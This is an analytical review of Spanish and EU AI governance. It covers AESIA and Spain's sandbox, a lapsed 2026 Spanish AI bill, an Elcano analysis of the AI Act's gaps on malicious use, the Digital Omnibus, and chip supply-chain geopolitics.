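The Spanish government presented a national AI strategy on 2 December 2020, eighteen months after Arteaga and Ortega proposed a national AI ecosystem. The strategy came with €600 million for AI measures, according to datos.gob.es' *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020). Most large European countries already had one by then, and the Commission had been urging the rest to follow, so the timing does not show that the proposal led to the strategy.

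The government replaced the strategy with a new one in May 2024. It has three parts: strengthening the foundations of AI development, spreading AI through companies and public services, and making AI transparent and responsible. The last part relies on AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. Casadomo (2024), a trade publication, reported that the agency was to supervise the responsible use of AI, serve as a centre for thought and analysis, and act as a point of reference abroad.

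Parliament authorised AESIA, which enforces the AI Act, in the budget for 2022. The government approved the agency's statute in August 2023 through BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), nearly a year before the Act came into force. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a government presentation, calls Spain the first European country with such an agency. The institute wrote very little about AESIA. Neither the workshop conclusions, issued in the month the statute appeared in the official gazette, nor the two versions of the generative AI study mention it. They therefore do not discuss whether it would have enough staff, how independent of the ministry it would be, or how it would share work with the data protection authority.

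The sandbox got more attention, nearly all of it favourable. In September 2023 the workshop organisers wrote that Spain had created a voluntary process for companies and won their trust. But no company had yet been through the process, because the government could not invite applications until it approved a decree that November (eSmartCity, 2023). The organisers added that Spanish officials accepted that the scheme needed to be carried out properly.

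The sandbox was a good idea. Companies would try to meet the draft Act's requirements with real systems, and regulators would learn which requirements were unclear or too costly before they became binding. The ministry held the closing event in June 2026. The Act now obliges every member state to set up a sandbox, so Spain can claim to have anticipated the law. The institute was well placed to study whether the sandbox also made compliance cheaper.

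Jorge-Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés wrote about Spain mainly as a diplomatic actor. They noted that it had launched the OECD's Global Forum on Technology with Britain and the United States, and that one of the two chairs of the UN's advisory body on AI was Spanish. They said the presidency promoted generative AI as an economic opportunity while protecting fundamental rights. This is close to how the government described its own policy, and they did not check it against what Spain did in the negotiations.

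### The bill of 2026

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but it leaves each government to name the national authorities and set the penalties. Spain tried to do so with an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in Congress. The cabinet approved the bill on 26 May 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana*, 2026).

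AESIA would have become the main supervisor and run the permanent national sandbox. Sector regulators would have kept control of AI in products such as toys, vehicles and medical devices. The data protection agency would have supervised border control and biometric systems, and the governing body of the judiciary would have supervised AI in the courts. Fines would have reached €35 million or 7% of turnover for the most serious offences, and €500,000 or 0.5% for the least serious.

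Parts of the bill went further than EU law. It would have required the central government to keep an inventory of the AI systems used in administrative procedures, including those that were not high-risk, and to appoint AI delegates to advise on projects and purchasing. The bill did not cover general-purpose models, because the European Commission supervises them.

The AI bill went to the economy committee on 8 June, with amendments due by the end of the month (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026). It had got no further when Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister, called a general election on 5 October for 29 November. The dissolution of parliament took effect the next day, and González Senosiain (2026), in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*, writes that it caused the bill to lapse. Caballero (2026), in *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco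 sanitario*, a report for the public broadcaster RTVE, also lists AI regulation among the measures that would not pass. On the eve of the vote, Europa Press' *Herencia para el nuevo Congreso* (2026) confirmed that only proposals from the regions and from citizens had survived, which excludes government bills such as this one.

The bill might have failed anyway. Three days before Sánchez called the election, the conservative PP, the far-right Vox and the Catalan party Junts voted down two of the government's housing decrees, and an organic law needs more support than a decree. The next government can reuse the text, but it must send it to the new Congress as a fresh bill. Until one passes, AESIA lacks the powers the bill would have given it. According to the ministry, Spanish authorities can impose fines only under a statute that defines the offences and the penalties.

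## The AI Act's gaps, chips and technological sovereignty, 2025 to 2026

On 17 February 2026, the Elcano Royal Institute published an analysis in which Paula Oliver Llorente, one of its researchers, asked whether the AI Act covers enough to serve as a model for other countries. Doubts about the Act's reach had appeared at the institute before. Arnal and Jorge Ricart (2023) wrote of a "lesser" Brussels Effect in AI in *Inteligencia artificial (i)*.

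### Nine kinds of malicious use

Oliver Llorente bases her argument in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* on the premise that foreign governments worried about AI safety will copy the Act only if it deals with the most serious risks, so large gaps will reduce its influence. She examines how the Act handles malicious use, which she defines by the intent to cause harm. This definition excludes accidents, and it also excludes attacks on AI systems themselves, which she calls malicious abuse.

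She used policy reports, academic research, reported incidents and the work of AI safety organisations to list nine kinds of malicious use, then compared the Act's provisions with each. In February 2026 she found that the Act provided almost no direct coverage of four, partial coverage of another four, and extensive coverage of one.

| Malicious use | What the Act provided | Coverage | Other rules she names |
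|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | General duties for models with systemic risk | Almost none | International conventions |
| Rogue AIs released on purpose | The same duties, plus human oversight of high-risk systems | Almost none | None |
| Autonomous weapons and military use | Nothing, unless the system also has civilian uses | Almost none | International efforts |
| Concentration of power | Limits on predictive policing, but nothing on corporate power | Almost none | Digital Markets Act, in part |
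| Disinformation and persuasion | A ban on manipulative techniques, and labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Partial | Digital Services Act, in part |
| Fake and abusive content | A ban on exploiting vulnerable people, and labels | Partial | Directive on intimate images |
| Fraud and scams | Labels that may make impersonation harder | Partial | Criminal law |
| Cyberattacks | Duties to protect high-risk systems from attack | Partial | Criminal law, Cyber Resilience Act |
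| State surveillance and oppression | Bans on social scoring, predictive policing and some biometric systems | Extensive | None |

Someone trying to make a bioweapon might ask a chatbot for help reproducing a known pathogen. The Act's banned practices do not include weapons design, and its list of high-risk uses does not include biology, so neither of the two strictest tiers applies. The person asking has no duties under the Act, which exempts personal, non-professional use. The relevant duties fall only on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Even those duties might not cover a small model built for drug discovery, because such models usually need far less computing power than the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Oliver Llorente concludes that the treaties against biological and chemical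 weapons are still the main safeguard.

She understates what the Act does here. Its preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 also calls for companies to always assess these dangers, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but a company that follows it must do specific work on several of the nine risks, including at least one that she classes as almost uncovered.

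Oliver Llorente's example of a safeguard that is too weak concerns personalised persuasion, in which a chatbot adapts its arguments to one person's weaknesses. The Act requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines, but she argues that recent suicides and even a murder show that people who know they are talking to a machine can still come under its influence. That is a good objection to labelling, but the cases are weak evidence about malicious use, which by her own definition requires someone to use AI in order to cause harm. She does not suggest that anyone used these chatbots for that purpose.

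### Why the gaps exist, and whether they matter abroad

According to Oliver Llorente, most of the gaps are deliberate. EU legislators meant the Act to cover what existing laws did not. Scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons were crimes before AI, and repeating those prohibitions would have burdened companies without adding protection. Legislators left out defence because it is the member states' responsibility, and personal use partly because no authority could monitor it without watching everyone.

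She also criticises the Act's repeated use of the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as too vague. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful models must guard against such misuse, but the phrase can mean many things. She expects companies to exploit this, and cites OpenAI's argument in court that it was not responsible when someone used ChatGPT for self-harm, because this was misuse of the product.

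Oliver Llorente accepts that the design makes sense inside the EU. But she argues that a government that copied only the AI Act would copy its gaps without the laws that fill them, and she doubts that anyone will adopt the EU's whole body of digital law. She concludes that the Act can't be exported as it stands.

It is fair to count only some of the harms that other laws address. Almost every country already punishes fraud, and nearly all have joined the treaty against biological weapons, so a government that copied the Act would lose little if those subjects were missing. But few countries have anything like the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, or the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest ones, so her objection holds for the harms those two laws cover. She also argues that AI makes crimes so much easier that the threat of prosecution deters fewer people.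 This is a good reason to put duties on the companies that build the models, though it doesn't matter much whether those duties are in the AI Act or another law.

The premise that the Act's coverage determines whether other countries copy it is weaker, and her own examples count against it. She reports that India is inspired by the Act's risk-based approach, human oversight requirements, data protection standards and central authority, none of which has much to do with malicious use. Some civil society groups in South Africa object to following European digital rules uncritically, and broader coverage would not address that objection. The Trump administration dislikes this kind of regulation altogether. The GDPR also exempts personal use and does not cover national security, yet Brazil and others modelled their own laws on it.

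Her premise also concerns only the half of the Brussels Effect in which governments copy the law. Gaps in the law give companies no reason to stop applying it worldwide. Closing them might even make companies more likely to create a separate product for Europe, because complying would cost more. Her analysis is useful as an audit of the Act, which nobody else at the institute had done, but it is much less convincing as a forecast of the Act's influence.

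She concedes some of this. She writes that foreign governments will also look at whether the Act prevents harm, which nobody can know until the whole Act applies, and whether it helps or hinders a European AI industry. She does not try to answer the question about industry, and thinks the political mood since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness would bias any answer.

She recommends that EU policymakers who still want others to imitate the Act check it against other classifications of risk, which include risks such as reckless behaviour by companies racing each other. She also recommends using the Act's periodic reviews to fill gaps, in particular by extending the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, a quick procedure in which the Commission changes details of a law without reopening all of it. Finally, she says policymakers should stop presenting the Act to partners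 as a finished blueprint and offer it as a basis for discussion.

The quick procedure would achieve less than she hopes, because the Commission can use it only to add uses within areas the list already names. Elections are one of those areas, and she does not mention that the Act already treats systems meant to sway voters as high-risk. A chatbot that persuades a lonely person to hand over their savings fits none of the areas easily. The EU could change how it talks about the Act without legislation, and doing so would be sensible even if her premise about coverage is wrong.

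### The Digital Omnibus on AI

When Oliver Llorente wrote, the Commission had already proposed to amend the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing from March 2026, explains that the Commission did so because governments had been slow to name their supervisory authorities and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Without those standards, companies could not be sure how to show that they complied. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

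Oliver Llorente had warned that the proposal would delay safeguards and reduce their coverage, and she was right about the delay. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Governments also got an extra year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes.

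The Parliament and the Council dropped some of the changes to the Act's coverage that she had feared. The Commission wanted to exempt providers from registering a system in the EU database when they judged its task too narrow to count as high-risk. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement but simplified the procedure. They also restored the rule that developers may process sensitive personal data to find bias only where strictly necessary.

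The delay has little effect on the risks on her list, because the high-risk duties were never the main protection against most of them. The omnibus did not postpone the bans on social scoring and similar practices, which have applied since February 2025, or the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

The amendments also closed part of a gap she had identified. She had complained that the Act left out sexual images of real people made without their consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and that labels gave victims little protection. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce either. Cooley explains that a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, as a "nudifier" app is, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without much technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards.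 The second case matters more because it applies to ordinary image generators. It also relies on "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the phrase she found too vague, so regulators and courts will have to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

The ban does not cover cloned voices used for extortion or non-sexual fabricated images that ruin someone's reputation. The Act does not apply to private individuals who make the images, though other laws may. Spanish authorities cannot yet fine anyone for breaking the ban, because the bill that would have let them do so lapsed. The Commission's AI Office can act in some cases, because the omnibus gave it sole charge of most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

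### Arnal on too many rules

In *La propuesta de la Comisión Europea para la simplificación de la normativa* (2026), a note written outside the institute for Fedea, a Spanish foundation for economic research, Judith Arnal argues that Europe has too much digital law. She writes that in less than a decade the EU has built the most ambitious and complex digital rulebook in the world. The rules were meant to protect rights, correct market failures and secure critical infrastructure, but in her view they have also become a growing source of legal uncertainty, compliance costs and fragmented supervision. The note's title describes the Commission's proposals as a first corrective adjustment rather than an end point.

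Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) also argued that the proposals fell far short of transformative reform and would introduce new inconsistencies. Events have so far supported the sceptics. Only the AI part of the package became law in July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments to the GDPR, the Data Act and the rules on network security were still under negotiation. The AI part gave companies more time but, by the firm's account, did not much reduce the work they have to do.

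Arnal commented on a draft of Oliver Llorente's paper, and both note that the EU has spread its rules on AI across many laws. Arnal thinks this makes the rules expensive to follow, while Oliver Llorente thinks it makes the AI Act hard to copy. A single digital code might address both concerns. Adding duties to the Act without changing the other laws would make the rules more expensive to follow, and Oliver Llorente recommends roughly this approach.

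Arnal's position is harder to identify in a longer report that she wrote with Manuel G. Bedia and German Rigau. Bedia is a vice-rector at the University of Zaragoza who has worked for the government on language technology, and Rigau is at the Basque language technology centre HiTZ. The Fundación Pablo Iglesias, which is linked to the Socialist party, published the report with a foreign ministry subsidy. It was not the institute's work either. The report is sometimes dated April 2026, but it cites web pages consulted on 31 May.

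Bedia, Arnal and Rigau (2026), in *Hacia una gobernanza global de la inteligencia artificial de propósito general*, reject the idea that less digital regulation will produce more innovation. They argue that Europe's regulators failed to act in time against the growth of the big technology companies because they measured power by prices and market shares, while those companies were accumulating data, talent and complementary businesses. They therefore want Europe to "innovate with regulation" by writing new rules for a digital economy. They also complain that overlaps between the GDPR, the AI Act and three data laws make it hard to use Europe's best data. The two positions are compatible if the aim is fewer but better rules. Still, the joint report puts more emphasis on the weakness of regulation, whereas the Fedea note puts more on its burden.

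### Pax Silica and the chip supply chain

Europe gets most of its AI hardware from elsewhere, whatever rules it adopts. Darío García de Viedma wrote about this in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, published on 14 January 2026. At a summit convened by the US State Department in Washington on 11 December 2025, a group of countries had signed a declaration on the supply chains for chips and AI. He lists the members as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD were guests.

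García de Viedma treats Dutch membership as evidence that Washington prefers to deal with European countries one at a time, but other sources cast doubt on whether the Netherlands is a member. *Pax Silica*, written by Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts for a Hungarian institute of international affairs, counts it among the important countries that have not signed. International Finance's *Pax Silica* leaves it out of a later list of signatories that includes Greece and Qatar.

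García de Viedma calls Pax Silica a non-binding statement of intent that creates no new policy and presents existing efforts in epic, Trump-style terms. Leverage comes instead from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. He counts more than 50 points where one region has over 65% of the world market. The United States dominates chip design, Taiwan and South Korea make the advanced chips, and the Netherlands has ASML. China refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths. American export rules reach much of this supply chain because they also bind foreign companies that use American technology.

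The aim of those rules has changed since Feás described the technology war in 2023. In December 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. García de Viedma explains this as a "moving gap", in which the United States sells China the previous generation of chips and uses the income to develop the next, so that China is always catching up. He also calls the decision a concession to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and this explanation fits the evidence at least as well. By his own figures, the American lead has shrunk from four or five years at the start of the Biden administration to between six and 18 months, which makes it harder to believe that the policy is meant to keep the gap constant.

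He divides the countries in the new arrangement into allies, which help make the technology and would have priority in a crisis, and clients, which may buy chips and AI services on Washington's terms. He thinks India, Vietnam and Mexico were left out because they have no frontier capability at any critical stage of production, while the Emirates were included for their sovereign wealth. If Greece has since joined, frontier capability can't be the whole explanation, and political loyalty probably matters more than he allows.

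The EU passed its Chips Act in 2023, but member governments mostly pursued their own projects. Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion for a factory that Intel then cancelled. Total investment came to barely €80 billion, and each euro of public money attracted much less private money than in the United States or Japan. García de Viedma argues that 27 separate industrial policies leave Europe with little bargaining power, which suits a US government that, in its security strategy, sees advantages in a divided Europe. Feás had warned of this fragmentation three years earlier.

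García de Viedma advises the EU to build alliances as an equal with both great and middle powers, and to prepare for a generation of more modular and efficient chips. The value of preparing for these chips depends on how AI develops. He expects the leading companies to stay dominant if AI continues to need ever larger models, but cheap mass production, where China is strong, to matter more if ordinary models become good enough for most purposes. He doesn't say where Europe would fit in either case. In an analysis that the Elcano Royal Institute published on 13 April 2026, Ignacio Álvarez Peralta is more confident that the EU still has economic leverage, provided it learns to use it for deterrence.

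On Spain, he mentions only PERTE Chip, a €12 billion programme for chip design, packaging and manufacturing. But his argument implies that Spain could either seek its own place in Pax Silica, as Greece apparently has, or hold out for a common European position. Joining on its own might bring quicker access, but it would add to the fragmentation he blames for Europe's weakness.

### What sovereignty would be for

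Bedia and colleagues explain more fully what Europe should do about its dependence. They define "cognitive sovereignty" as a society's capacity to obtain, develop, audit and govern the systems that shape its information, decisions and economy. The purpose is to avoid critical dependence on outsiders whose interests may diverge from Europe's, rather than to become self-sufficient, which they consider unrealistic.

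The economic chapter draws on three earlier pieces by Arnal, including one on the generative AI value chain that the institute published in September 2025. She divides the chain into infrastructure, data, models and applications. Nvidia has about 90% of the market for designing AI chips, and three American companies have about 70% of the world's cloud computing. The same companies operate in several layers, which matters more than their share of any one layer. Amazon, for instance, rents out computing power, designs chips, distributes models and invests in Anthropic.

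She judges policy by whether the market is "contestable", meaning that newcomers can enter on reasonable terms. Customers should be able to move their data and leave a cloud provider without excessive cost, regulators should watch deals between companies at different layers, and governments should avoid purchases that lock them in. The supplier's nationality should matter little in an open market. For critical services, every company would have to meet the same requirements on security, audit and continuity of access, with extra guarantees where foreign jurisdiction creates a particular risk. This idea of autonomy is more demanding than that of the 2023 workshops and less protectionist than "buy European".

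Bedia and colleagues also see Europe's start-up policy failing in cloud computing. A company may train its model on a public European supercomputer and then have to sell it through an American cloud, whose owner takes a share and sets the terms. They want public computing infrastructure, open models that anyone can inspect, and specialised systems built on Europe's health and industrial data. The example they want Europe to follow is Apertus, an AI model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025.

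They are scathing about the Commission's AI gigafactories, a €20 billion plan for five very large computing centres. By comparison, Meta alone planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in one year. They argue that the centres would be too small and too late to compete in the largest models, and bigger than necessary for the medium-sized specialised models in which Europe might do well. They put more faith in efficiency. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported training costs of $5 million to $6 million, against an estimated $100 million for GPT-4. They warn that these figures should be treated with caution, but conclude that clever algorithms can overcome a shortage of hardware. They also see signs that scaling up models is bringing smaller gains, though at the end of 2026 the best models still come from companies with enormous computing power.

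The report carelessly describes Gemini and Baidu as products of small start-ups, although Gemini belongs to Google and Baidu is one of China's largest internet companies. Despite its title, it covers the global governance of general-purpose AI in little more than a paragraph on the United Nations. Bedia and colleagues want public AI infrastructure comparable to roads or electricity, and suggest drawing on European pension funds and insurers for investment. The larger omission is that they do not estimate what this infrastructure would cost or explain why those investors would accept the risk.
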